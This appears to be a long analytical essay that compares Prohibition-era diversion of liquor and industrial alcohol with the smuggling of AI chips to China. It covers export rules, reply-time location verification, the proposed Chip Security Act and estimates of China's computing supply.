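Medicinal whisky gives better evidence that control at a few sites can work, because the main change came before the boom in corn sugar. In the first years of Prohibition, bootleggers bribed government agents to let whisky out of the distillers' warehouses. The government then moved the stock from more than 300 distilleries into 30 warehouses under constant guard. Andrews told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had recently acted on a tip about a Kentucky warehouse and found every barrel full.

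But the leak had moved to the drugstores. A druggist entitled to 20 cases of medicinal whisky could have them mixed with three times as much plain alcohol, keep 20 cases of the mixture and leave 60 for a bootlegger. Andrews said this went on in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and probably in other large cities. He had no power over how medicinal whisky was distributed and was asking Congress for that power.

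### What the alcohol permits suggest about chips

Both kinds of alcohol leaked less where the government could watch a few large sites, and more after the goods had changed hands. Chips should leak the same way, since most known cases begin with a customer's order rather than with goods missing from a factory. A compliance officer at a server maker sees every large order, unlike a border patrol. But the commission's main safeguard relied on honest producers, and the Super Micro case suggests how that can fail, since prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker of helping the false buyers.

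In both trades, enforcement is weakest at the second sale, but for different reasons. Federal agents in the 1920s could visit a cover house in Philadelphia but were unsure of their right to see its books. American law still covers an AI chip at its second or third sale, but the firm that holds the records may be in Kuala Lumpur, where the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot easily visit it.

The November 2026 rule should spare the Bureau some of Andrews's trouble in court. He had to prove misconduct to remove a bad permit holder, whereas most buyers in the five listed countries now need the Bureau's approval before a sale. The rule will catch careless applicants but do less to stop front companies with good paperwork, and Andrews's experience suggests that the largest diverters will have the best paperwork.

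Closing the independent denaturing plants did industry little harm, since distillers could do the same work. Nvidia and the server makers could also ask whether each reseller between them and the final user has any commercial reason to exist. Some resellers would pass this test easily, because they provide credit or maintenance that the manufacturer does not.

Lawful owners who lose their market may also pose a risk. By 1930 chemists could make alcohol cheaply from oil and natural gas, and the commission feared that distillers with idle plants would look for other buyers. Asian data centres that bought B300s to rent to Chinese customers are now in a similar position.

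Part of the decline in the diversion of industrial alcohol after 1926 will probably not be repeated with chips. Bootleggers who gave up industrial alcohol could distil corn sugar instead, but a Chinese company that cannot get smuggled Nvidia chips must compete for a limited supply from Huawei, so it has more reason to keep looking for a false buyer.

Denaturing has only a loose counterpart in chips. It failed because a competent chemist could remove any additive mild enough for perfume. The slowed-down chips that Nvidia designed for China were a similar compromise, and the H20 remained useful for running models. A diverted Blackwell needs no treatment, so the chip trade has no equivalent of the plants that cleaned denatured alcohol for police to find.

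In both trades, officials had to protect a lawful business much larger than the leak they were trying to stop. Andrews considered it his job to look after legitimate industry "quite as much as" to stop diversion, and he could not shut off specially denatured alcohol without closing honest factories. Those factories had a reason to help him because sham competitors were underselling them, and their trade associations worked with the government to reduce abuse of permits. The commission thought this arrangement was useful on the whole, but saw drawbacks in a regulator being so close to the firms it regulated. Honest cloud companies in Southeast Asia may have a similar motive to report false buyers, who compete with them for scarce chips.

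## Can a chip be followed after it is sold?

Officials in the 1920s lost track of industrial alcohol once a manufacturer had sold it as hair tonic, and a case of whisky was even harder to follow. Bottles looked much alike, bootleggers could change the labels, and drinking the whisky destroyed the evidence. An AI chip keeps its identity for as long as it works, usually several years. It should be far easier to trace than spirits, but sellers and governments have made little use of the features that would help them do so.

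| | Liquor in the 1920s | AI chips | Use made of it so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Distilleries in several countries and a great many illicit stills | A few designers, with most production in Taiwan | Sellers see the first order, but often not the final user |
| Identity of each unit | None that lasted; labels were easy to forge | A serial number and, in advanced chips, a secret digital key | The American government has no register of owners |
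| Price of each unit | Low enough to pay in cash | Tens of thousands of dollars | Investigators read the payment records afterwards |
| What the user needs | A glass | A server, a building, a fast network and a lot of electricity | Landlords have no duty to report suspicious tenants |
| Dependence on the maker | None | Software updates, spare parts and repairs | Nvidia refuses service to diverted systems, but people still buy them |

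### Serial numbers without a register

The roughly 50,000 processors that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites presumably all have serial numbers. The manufacturer can use a serial number to look up who first bought a chip, but not to find where the chip is now. An inspector who reads only the label can also be fooled, as allegedly happened with the replica servers in the Super Micro case.

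Inspectors also lack a list to check against. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the Bureau of Industry and Security can learn from licence applications and export filings how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many should be at a given site today. (Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling.) The Bureau requires inventory logs only from data-centre operators that hold a special advance approval, who must also report twice a year. An inspector without a list can still notice that a building is too small for the chips a company claims to have, but cannot tell which chips are missing.

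Nvidia's or a server maker's legal responsibility for a chip usually ends at the first resale, unless the company knew that the reseller meant to divert it. The company must ask questions when it sees a warning sign, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but American officials may need help from the resellers' governments to check their files. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, but these supply many small resellers around the world. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) concluded that nobody could then know where an exported chip was or who owned it.

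Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether machines run and look for tampered labels. They also propose random return requests, which are cheaper and need no visit. The Bureau would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip back from another country. Data centres already remove chips to replace faulty ones. In one fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

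A few requests would be enough to expose a large diversion. If half of a company's chips are gone, five random requests have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.5^5). If only a tenth are gone, a 95% chance takes 29 requests. But the Bureau would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would need to be able to tell a genuine chip from a replica.

### Measuring distance by reply time

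Location verification means any technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Inspections and return requests are physical checks. A technical check can run at any hour from another country, by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
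2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel to the chip and back. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, then

distance from the server ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

A chip that replies to a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there cannot reply in under about 26 milliseconds. Kuala Lumpur is close enough for a 5-millisecond reply. If a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur and they reply that quickly, they are not in China.

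| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply to a Singapore server |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Hanoi | 2,200 km | 22 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

Actual replies take longer than these minimums, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of where a chip is. One that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. A fast reply is much stronger evidence, because no network can carry a signal faster than light travels in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. Even at that speed, a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds.

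With a server in Singapore, the check can easily distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but it would struggle to distinguish Vietnam from China, because the fastest possible replies from Hanoi and Shenzhen differ by only 4 milliseconds. A server in Hanoi would do better, but the Chinese border is less than 150 km from the city, so only a reply in little more than a millisecond would rule China out. C4ADS found restricted chips going from Vietnam to China, so the operators would need servers very close to the data centres in Vietnam. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers around high-risk countries and a register of where each chip should be.

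Several servers can narrow the area further, because each reply time limits the chip to a circle on the map and the chip must be inside all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a statistical alternative that uses past measurements from each server to estimate a chip's most likely location from its reply times. This is more precise but assumes that the network behaves as it did before. The physical limit is therefore safer for a legal accusation, though the statistical estimate is good enough to decide which data centre to visit first.

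Reply times are a poor way to enforce some parts of the American rules. The November 2026 rule covers transfers between companies within Malaysia, but a 5-millisecond reply can't show which Malaysian company has a chip, or even whether the chip is in southern Malaysia or Singapore. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively low in precision. The low precision is a serious weakness for tracking a chip between buildings, but much less of one for detecting whether a chip has moved from Malaysia to China.

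### What the check assumes, and what no reply means

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- Nobody can copy the secret key out of the chip. Otherwise a reply would show only where a copy of the key is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they can be on existing chips.
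- The chip is running and has a connection to the landmark server. A chip in a crate can't reply.
- The landmark servers are where their operator says they are, and nobody has interfered with them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chipmakers set them up. A chipmaker has the technical skill, but it also earns money from the customers it would be checking, so the Bureau would want some way to audit the results.

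Location software works only while a chip is running, and this limit matters most for smuggling. If prosecutors are right about the Super Micro case, the diverted servers may never have run in the country where they were supposed to stay. The software would have produced no false reply and no alarm from Shenzhen, so the only sign would have been that thousands of servers never replied.

A company cannot be convicted just because its chips do not reply, since they may be broken, waiting for a building to be finished, or in a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. But an inspector can check each of these explanations. Breakdowns affect a small share of a fleet at a time. If the building is unfinished, the working servers should be there in crates, and a secure data centre can allow a visit. If a company has bought 2,000 servers and none has replied six months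 after delivery, the Bureau has good reason to inspect before the company receives any more.

The Bureau or the seller has to decide what happens when chips don't reply. Smugglers could leave the software off if a missing reply had no consequences, but automatically blocking the next order would cut off honest buyers whose construction was delayed. A reasonable compromise would be a deadline for the first reply, with extensions for owners who let someone inspect the crates. With that rule, investigators could have asked about the spring 2025 shipments within months. The chips would already have been in China, so the deadline would mainly affect the next order.

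### Tests and Nvidia's own software

Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version of the reply-time check has already worked on H100s. The prototype is evidence that existing chips can support the check, but not that it would work across hundreds of data centres, some run by people who want it to fail. Avellar and Grunewald say the method could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, written a year earlier, estimated two to four years.

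Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy about four smuggled B300 servers at the prices stallholders in Shenzhen were asking in November 2026.

Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers use it to monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing a location check that uses delays in communication with its servers, and that the check will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

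Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, so a smuggler could decline it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for the Bureau's audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery.

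The requirement covers the type of business that Megaspeed said it was in, but not buyers that aren't neoclouds or that have their headquarters in the United States. The software had also reached only slightly more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The announcement also described a tool that customers will use to present the evidence themselves. How far the Bureau can rely on that evidence depends on whether customers can alter it or leave chips out, and on whether the Bureau compares it with Nvidia's sales records.

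### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something broader through the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and approved unanimously by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, a leading supporter, reported that all three would go into the Senate's version.

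Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last known obstacle on 3 December by agreeing to include the three bills in the defence bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and the House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Chip Security Act was not yet law, because the defence bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so this one would probably pass too.

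Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered the fullest version of the provisions in June, as an amendment to the House defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed the details since. The amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" for any advanced data-centre chip, or computer containing one, that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which means a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other that the Secretary of Commerce names.

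The Secretary could choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body the Secretary considers reliable; American companies must also keep secure control of the chips
- reply-time checks using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

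The requirements could differ by region and by company. Microsoft might only have to sign statements about its Malaysian data centres, for example, while an unfamiliar local firm might have to run the software.

From the day the bill became law, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and a year to bring the final rule into force. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, these dates would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027. A review of possible improvements would follow within two years of enactment and then annually for three years. After each review, Commerce would have up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms.

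The Secretary would also gain the power to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. He could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips to supply the information. This would fill the gap that Avellar and Grunewald describe. Prohibition officials doubted that they could demand such records from the firms that bought hair tonic. If Washington agreed to share the record, Malaysia could also get from it the list of importers its trade minister asked for. The amendment permits the Secretary to keep the record but does not require it.

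The final rule could also require companies to tell the Bureau when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when they find signs of tampering. They would first get a reasonable time to check and repair the mechanism. This provision would attach a consequence to a missing reply, but the final rule need not include it either.

### The dispute over the Act

The chip industry first objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a different account from MIT Technology Review. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can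 do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence. Nvidia's actions are stronger evidence. By the end of November the company was requiring some customers to use software that verifies a chip's location, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such checks are infeasible. Calling the checks untested is fairer, because a trial on honest customers' machines would not show how well they work against smugglers.

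A second objection is that a function that answers outside messages gives attackers one more thing to probe, and a bank or a foreign ministry may not want its chips to report to American servers. The amendment directs the Secretary to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when he develops stronger mechanisms, and to analyse whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a way to reveal less. The chip could measure the delay to a landmark server without identifying itself, then report only that it is in a permitted area.

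Chinese officials go further and worry that the chips might contain hidden functions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A year later Beijing attacked all three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The suspicion matters for lawful trade because the amendment also covers chips that Commerce licenses for China. A Chinese company that buys an H200 under licence has already told the American government where the chip will be, so a location check should reveal little new, but the buyer can't easily confirm that the software does nothing else.

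Supporters point out that the bill does not require a remote "off" switch. The amendment says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside a set area). This is weaker than a prohibition, because the Secretary keeps his other enforcement powers and the clause doesn't bar him from using them to require such mechanisms. A flat ban on kill switches would reassure foreign buyers more.

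The industry also worries about losing sales. If buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could get comparable chips without American tracking, some would. For now they have few other suppliers, since Huawei cannot make enough chips for China. The amendment would let the Secretary waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and existing powers had failed to deal with foreign rivals. He would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. He would also have to consider whether countries could receive chips more easily if the chips had the mechanisms. Tracking could then help an honest Malaysian data centre, which now needs a licence because of what its neighbours might do.

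Other critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic" and that the deadlines are too long. Rehman wants random or short-notice inspections, like those of nuclear sites, because a company with advance warning can prepare the site. The amendment lets the Secretary order surprise visits or accept scheduled ones. If he chose scheduled counts of boxes and labels, chips could satisfy the Act by passing checks no stricter than those the Super Micro replicas allegedly passed.

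The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, so the checks may stay weaker than they could be. Location software can run on today's chips, but protecting the secret key better probably requires redesigning them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* judged that the H100's protection against restoring older firmware (the software built into the chip) was probably not secure enough, and that new chips might be needed. Nvidia releases new chip generations often enough to add such protection voluntarily, but the amendment would not require it to.

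The amendment also leaves out chips inside the United States. That spares American data centres the paperwork, but a front company with a Florida address could receive chips that have no location software and export them without a licence. Nvidia could close this gap by installing the software on every chip it makes. The Act also excludes gaming processors, although Chinese companies have modified them to run AI models. No American rule can make the owner of a chip already in China switch the software on.

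## Other ways to fill the gap, and what a leaky ban still achieves

Even a perfect location check would leave China with most of its AI computing power, because Chinese firms also make their own chips, buy permitted ones from abroad and rent time on chips in other countries. American drinkers had alternatives to smuggled whisky too, and the most important was liquor distilled in the United States.

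### Corn sugar and stills

A still heats a fermented mash to separate out the alcohol. Alcohol boils at 78°C and water at 100°C, so the first vapour is rich in alcohol, and a cooled pipe turns it back into liquid. Anyone with a boiler, copper tubing, sugar, yeast and water could make liquor this way in a barn or a city basement a few days after mixing the mash.

The best evidence of this business's growth is the output of corn sugar, which rose from 157 million pounds in 1919 to 896 million in 1929. Lemann knew of no lawful use that adequately explained the increase. Fermentation turns at most about half the weight of sugar into alcohol, so the extra 739 million pounds could have made more than 100 million gallons of 100-proof spirit. The Prohibition Bureau estimated that the stills made 59.9 million gallons from all materials in the year to June 1930. Food manufacturers doubtless used some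 of the extra sugar, and moonshiners wasted some, but the increase was still more than enough to have supplied the whole illicit distilling trade.

In the same year federal officers reported seizing 16,180 distilleries and 8,138 stills, or about 67 a day in all, along with 34 million gallons of mash. If the mash was a tenth alcohol, it would have yielded nearly 7 million gallons of spirit, so the seizures took roughly a tenth of the moonshiners' potential output. A distiller could absorb that loss if he could soon buy another still.

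Lemann concluded that the federal government could handle smuggling and industrial alcohol but not the stills. The prohibition service had 1,786 agents and investigators for the whole country. Advisers to the Wickersham Commission proposed about 3,000, but Lemann thought the job would take many thousands, along with more judges and prisons. Liquor offenders already made up more than a third of the inmates in the five main federal prisons, and their number had more than doubled in a year. If American patrols had closed the Detroit River completely, most drinkers would probably have bought moonshine instead, perhaps in bottles with the same Canadian labels.

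### Where China's computing power comes from

China's AI developers have had to draw on several sources, none of which can expand as easily as moonshine production. ChinaTalk estimated the size of each soon after the Super Micro indictment of March 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
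| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought lawfully from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power that China's models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after they had finished. Because the ranges are so wide, the close match may be partly luck.

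With Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling, its share of the total would be about a fifth.

### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and several smaller designers supply the rest.

Very few companies can build the machines needed to make AI chips. Lithography machines print the patterns for billions of transistors onto a silicon wafer, and American export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI wrote that China's own versions probably won't arrive until after 2030. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, therefore has to expose layers repeatedly on older machines, which is slower and riskier. It fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does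 for Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation.

Defects limit the size of each die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer, then roughly

share of dies that work = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 45% of 400 mm² dies. Those are roughly the die sizes of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and its successor, the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to increase the share that work.

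The tighter limit for now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. The shortage decides which chips Huawei can make this year:

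| Ascend chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, more easily available memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of Huawei's chips this year will therefore contain foreign HBM. Many of the 910C's processor dies also reportedly came from TSMC. ChinaTalk estimates that the 910C makes up more than half of Chinese-made computing power, so part of that supply came from abroad as components. Totals for smuggled chips don't include these components.

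Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that share could stay around 1% through 2028. To reach even 11% in 2028, Huawei would have to smuggle ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Epoch AI calls that implausible. In its optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

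Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 3% instead of 1% if measured by memory speed, which matters more for running models. By that measure, its 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 per dollar. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Training has been harder, though. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

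### Chips that China bought lawfully

ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the computing power China has lawfully imported arrived in the year to October 2023. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 to get through a gap in the first American limits. The H800 matched the H100 in arithmetic speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. China bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s before the Commerce Department tightened the limits. The weaker H20, of which China bought about 1.5 million, accounts for almost half of the lawfully imported computing power.

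Licensed sales of the H200 could have changed this picture in 2026, but Beijing is limiting imports, and about 600,000 of the chips are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Admitting them would more than double China's lawful imports. Together they have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

### Drinking in Windsor, computing in Johor

Some Detroiters crossed the river to drink in Windsor instead of buying from smugglers. The roadhouses that served them usually broke Ontario law, but customers who drank their whisky in Canada imported nothing into the United States. No one seems to have counted these visitors, and few people who lived far from the border could have made the trip.

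Renting computing power works the same way but requires no journey. A Chinese company sends its data and instructions to a data centre in, say, the Malaysian state of Johor, the chips there process them, and the results come back over the network. ChinaTalk found this the hardest source to measure. It estimated the size of known projects from reports and tender documents, then multiplied the result to allow for rentals that nobody had noticed. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none gave a figure.

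ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese firms could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. That seems wrong. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, so it matters little whether the engineers are in Johor or Beijing.

Before the November 2026 rule on rentals, Representative Michael Lawler complained to Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a milder bill, introduced by two other representatives in June, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report customers they suspect of misusing their services.

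The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for either bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule binds data centre owners as well as exporters, so an owner who later starts providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold of roughly 760 H100s needs a licence. The Bureau decides these applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to Blackwell chips bound for China.

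It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. At the speed Epoch AI gives for the B300, about 220 chips, or 28 servers, are enough. Since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, the limit rules out serious training without a licence. It is much less of an obstacle to running finished models, because a company can spread that work across many sites. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether the Bureau might treat them as linked and count them together, and whether to keep the computing for Chinese customers separate. Chinese firms would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, each just under the threshold, to replace all the rented computing in ChinaTalk's estimate.

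The exemption for recommendation systems will be harder to police. ByteDance could use the same chips to choose videos for TikTok users and to train a language model, so a data-centre operator would have to find out what its customer was running. The Bureau can at least require the operator to ask, which US officials could not require of a Windsor roadhouse. The rule is still interim, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The industry will probably ask for a higher threshold.

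### How much less did Americans drink?

Prohibition failed to stop drinking, but it may have reduced it. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists have had to infer consumption from other records. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. The usual measures are deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and from alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness.

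They found that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of the ban, then climbed back to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. It barely changed from the last years of the ban to the period just after repeal. An older estimate by the economist Clark Warburton, cited in the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, is that alcohol purchases fell by 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30. Lemann also believed that Americans were drinking considerably less in 1930 than before the ban, but still far too much for anyone to call the law a success.

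None of these comparisons isolates the law's effect. Drinking had been declining since 1910, according to the Cato Institute, and it reached its lowest point in 1921, during a depression, when many people had less money to spend.

Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, tried to separate the ban's effect from these other influences. Cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 people per 100,000 each year during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. Earlier writers compared years such as 1915 and 1925 and credited the ban with cutting deaths by almost half. But the death rate had been falling slowly since 1908 and quickly from about 1916, and by 1919 it was almost down to its 1920 level. The national ban began only in 1920, so it could not have caused this earlier fall.

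State bans don't explain the early fall either. Thirty-one states had gone dry by 1918, but 52% of Americans lived in the others, and several dry states let people order liquor from outside. Alabama allowed two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Dills and Miron compared death rates state by state and concluded that constitutional Prohibition had lowered them by about 10–20%. Earlier federal measures, including wartime restrictions and higher taxes, may have caused part of the fall before 1920.

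Cirrhosis deaths are an imperfect measure of drinking. The disease usually takes years of heavy drinking to develop, but a damaged liver can recover if the drinker stops, so deaths may respond faster to a fall in drinking than to a rise. If so, the recovery in drinking during the 1920s would have shown up late in the death rate, and the absence of a jump after repeal means little. Dills and Miron found only mild signs of this pattern in modern data from sixteen countries. Moderate drinkers rarely die of cirrhosis, so a ban that persuaded many of them to give up would barely change the death rate.

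*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) gives a lower estimate still, finding that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron offered three possible reasons. Drinkers may not care much about price, the ban may have made liquor more attractive, or it may not have raised prices much because illegal suppliers could evade the law cheaply. He thought existing data gave some support to the last explanation, and the Wickersham Commission's evidence on whisky prices also gives it some support.

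Miron worked on three of these studies, so they aren't independent. They also answer different questions. Drinking in the later 1920s was probably 20% to 40% below its prewar level, and the constitutional ban probably caused only part of that drop. The ban's effect was largest in the first years and shrank as moonshiners expanded.

### What the chip ban has withheld

China's computing power has grown every year since 2022, so the chip ban did not cause an initial collapse like the one in drinking under Prohibition. Its effect is the difference between the computing power China has and what it would have bought without the ban, and no one can observe the latter.

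The United States has 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China has about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That would give Colossus 2 nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-made chips.

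Old stock also loses importance quickly, because the world's new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, by Epoch AI's estimate. Smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which Nvidia would produce in about eleven days at its expected 2026 rate. If smugglers matched their 2025 total of 480,000 this year, their chips and Huawei's together would equal 6% of Nvidia's production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* similarly concludes that smuggling seems unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap with American firms significantly.

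Some of that gap would exist without a ban. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would have bought fewer chips anyway. But sellers in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the American price in November, which suggests buyers there would buy many more chips at the American price.

A proposal to relax the ban gives the best indication of how much it withholds. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would supply more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million is slightly more than ChinaTalk's total for all sources combined, so the sales could have doubled China's computing power in a year. Beijing might have refused most of the chips, as it has refused most of the H200s on offer.

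How far the shortage holds back Chinese AI is less certain. Janet Egan, who co-wrote a CNAS study of the H200 policy, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms and model designs, citing DeepSeek's strong, cheap models. Both can be true, because better algorithms help China keep up in what its models can do without closing the gap in how many it can train and run. American developers can adopt the same improvements, and DeepSeek publishes much of its work.

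### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The most serious argument against the ban is that it gives Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips must use Huawei's, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve. Epoch AI describes how this could work. AI developers push chips to their limits and find software faults. The chipmaker fixes the faults and uses what it learns to design the next chip, and better chips attract more developers. Nvidia built much of its lead this way, and the scarcity of its chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to help Huawei do the same.

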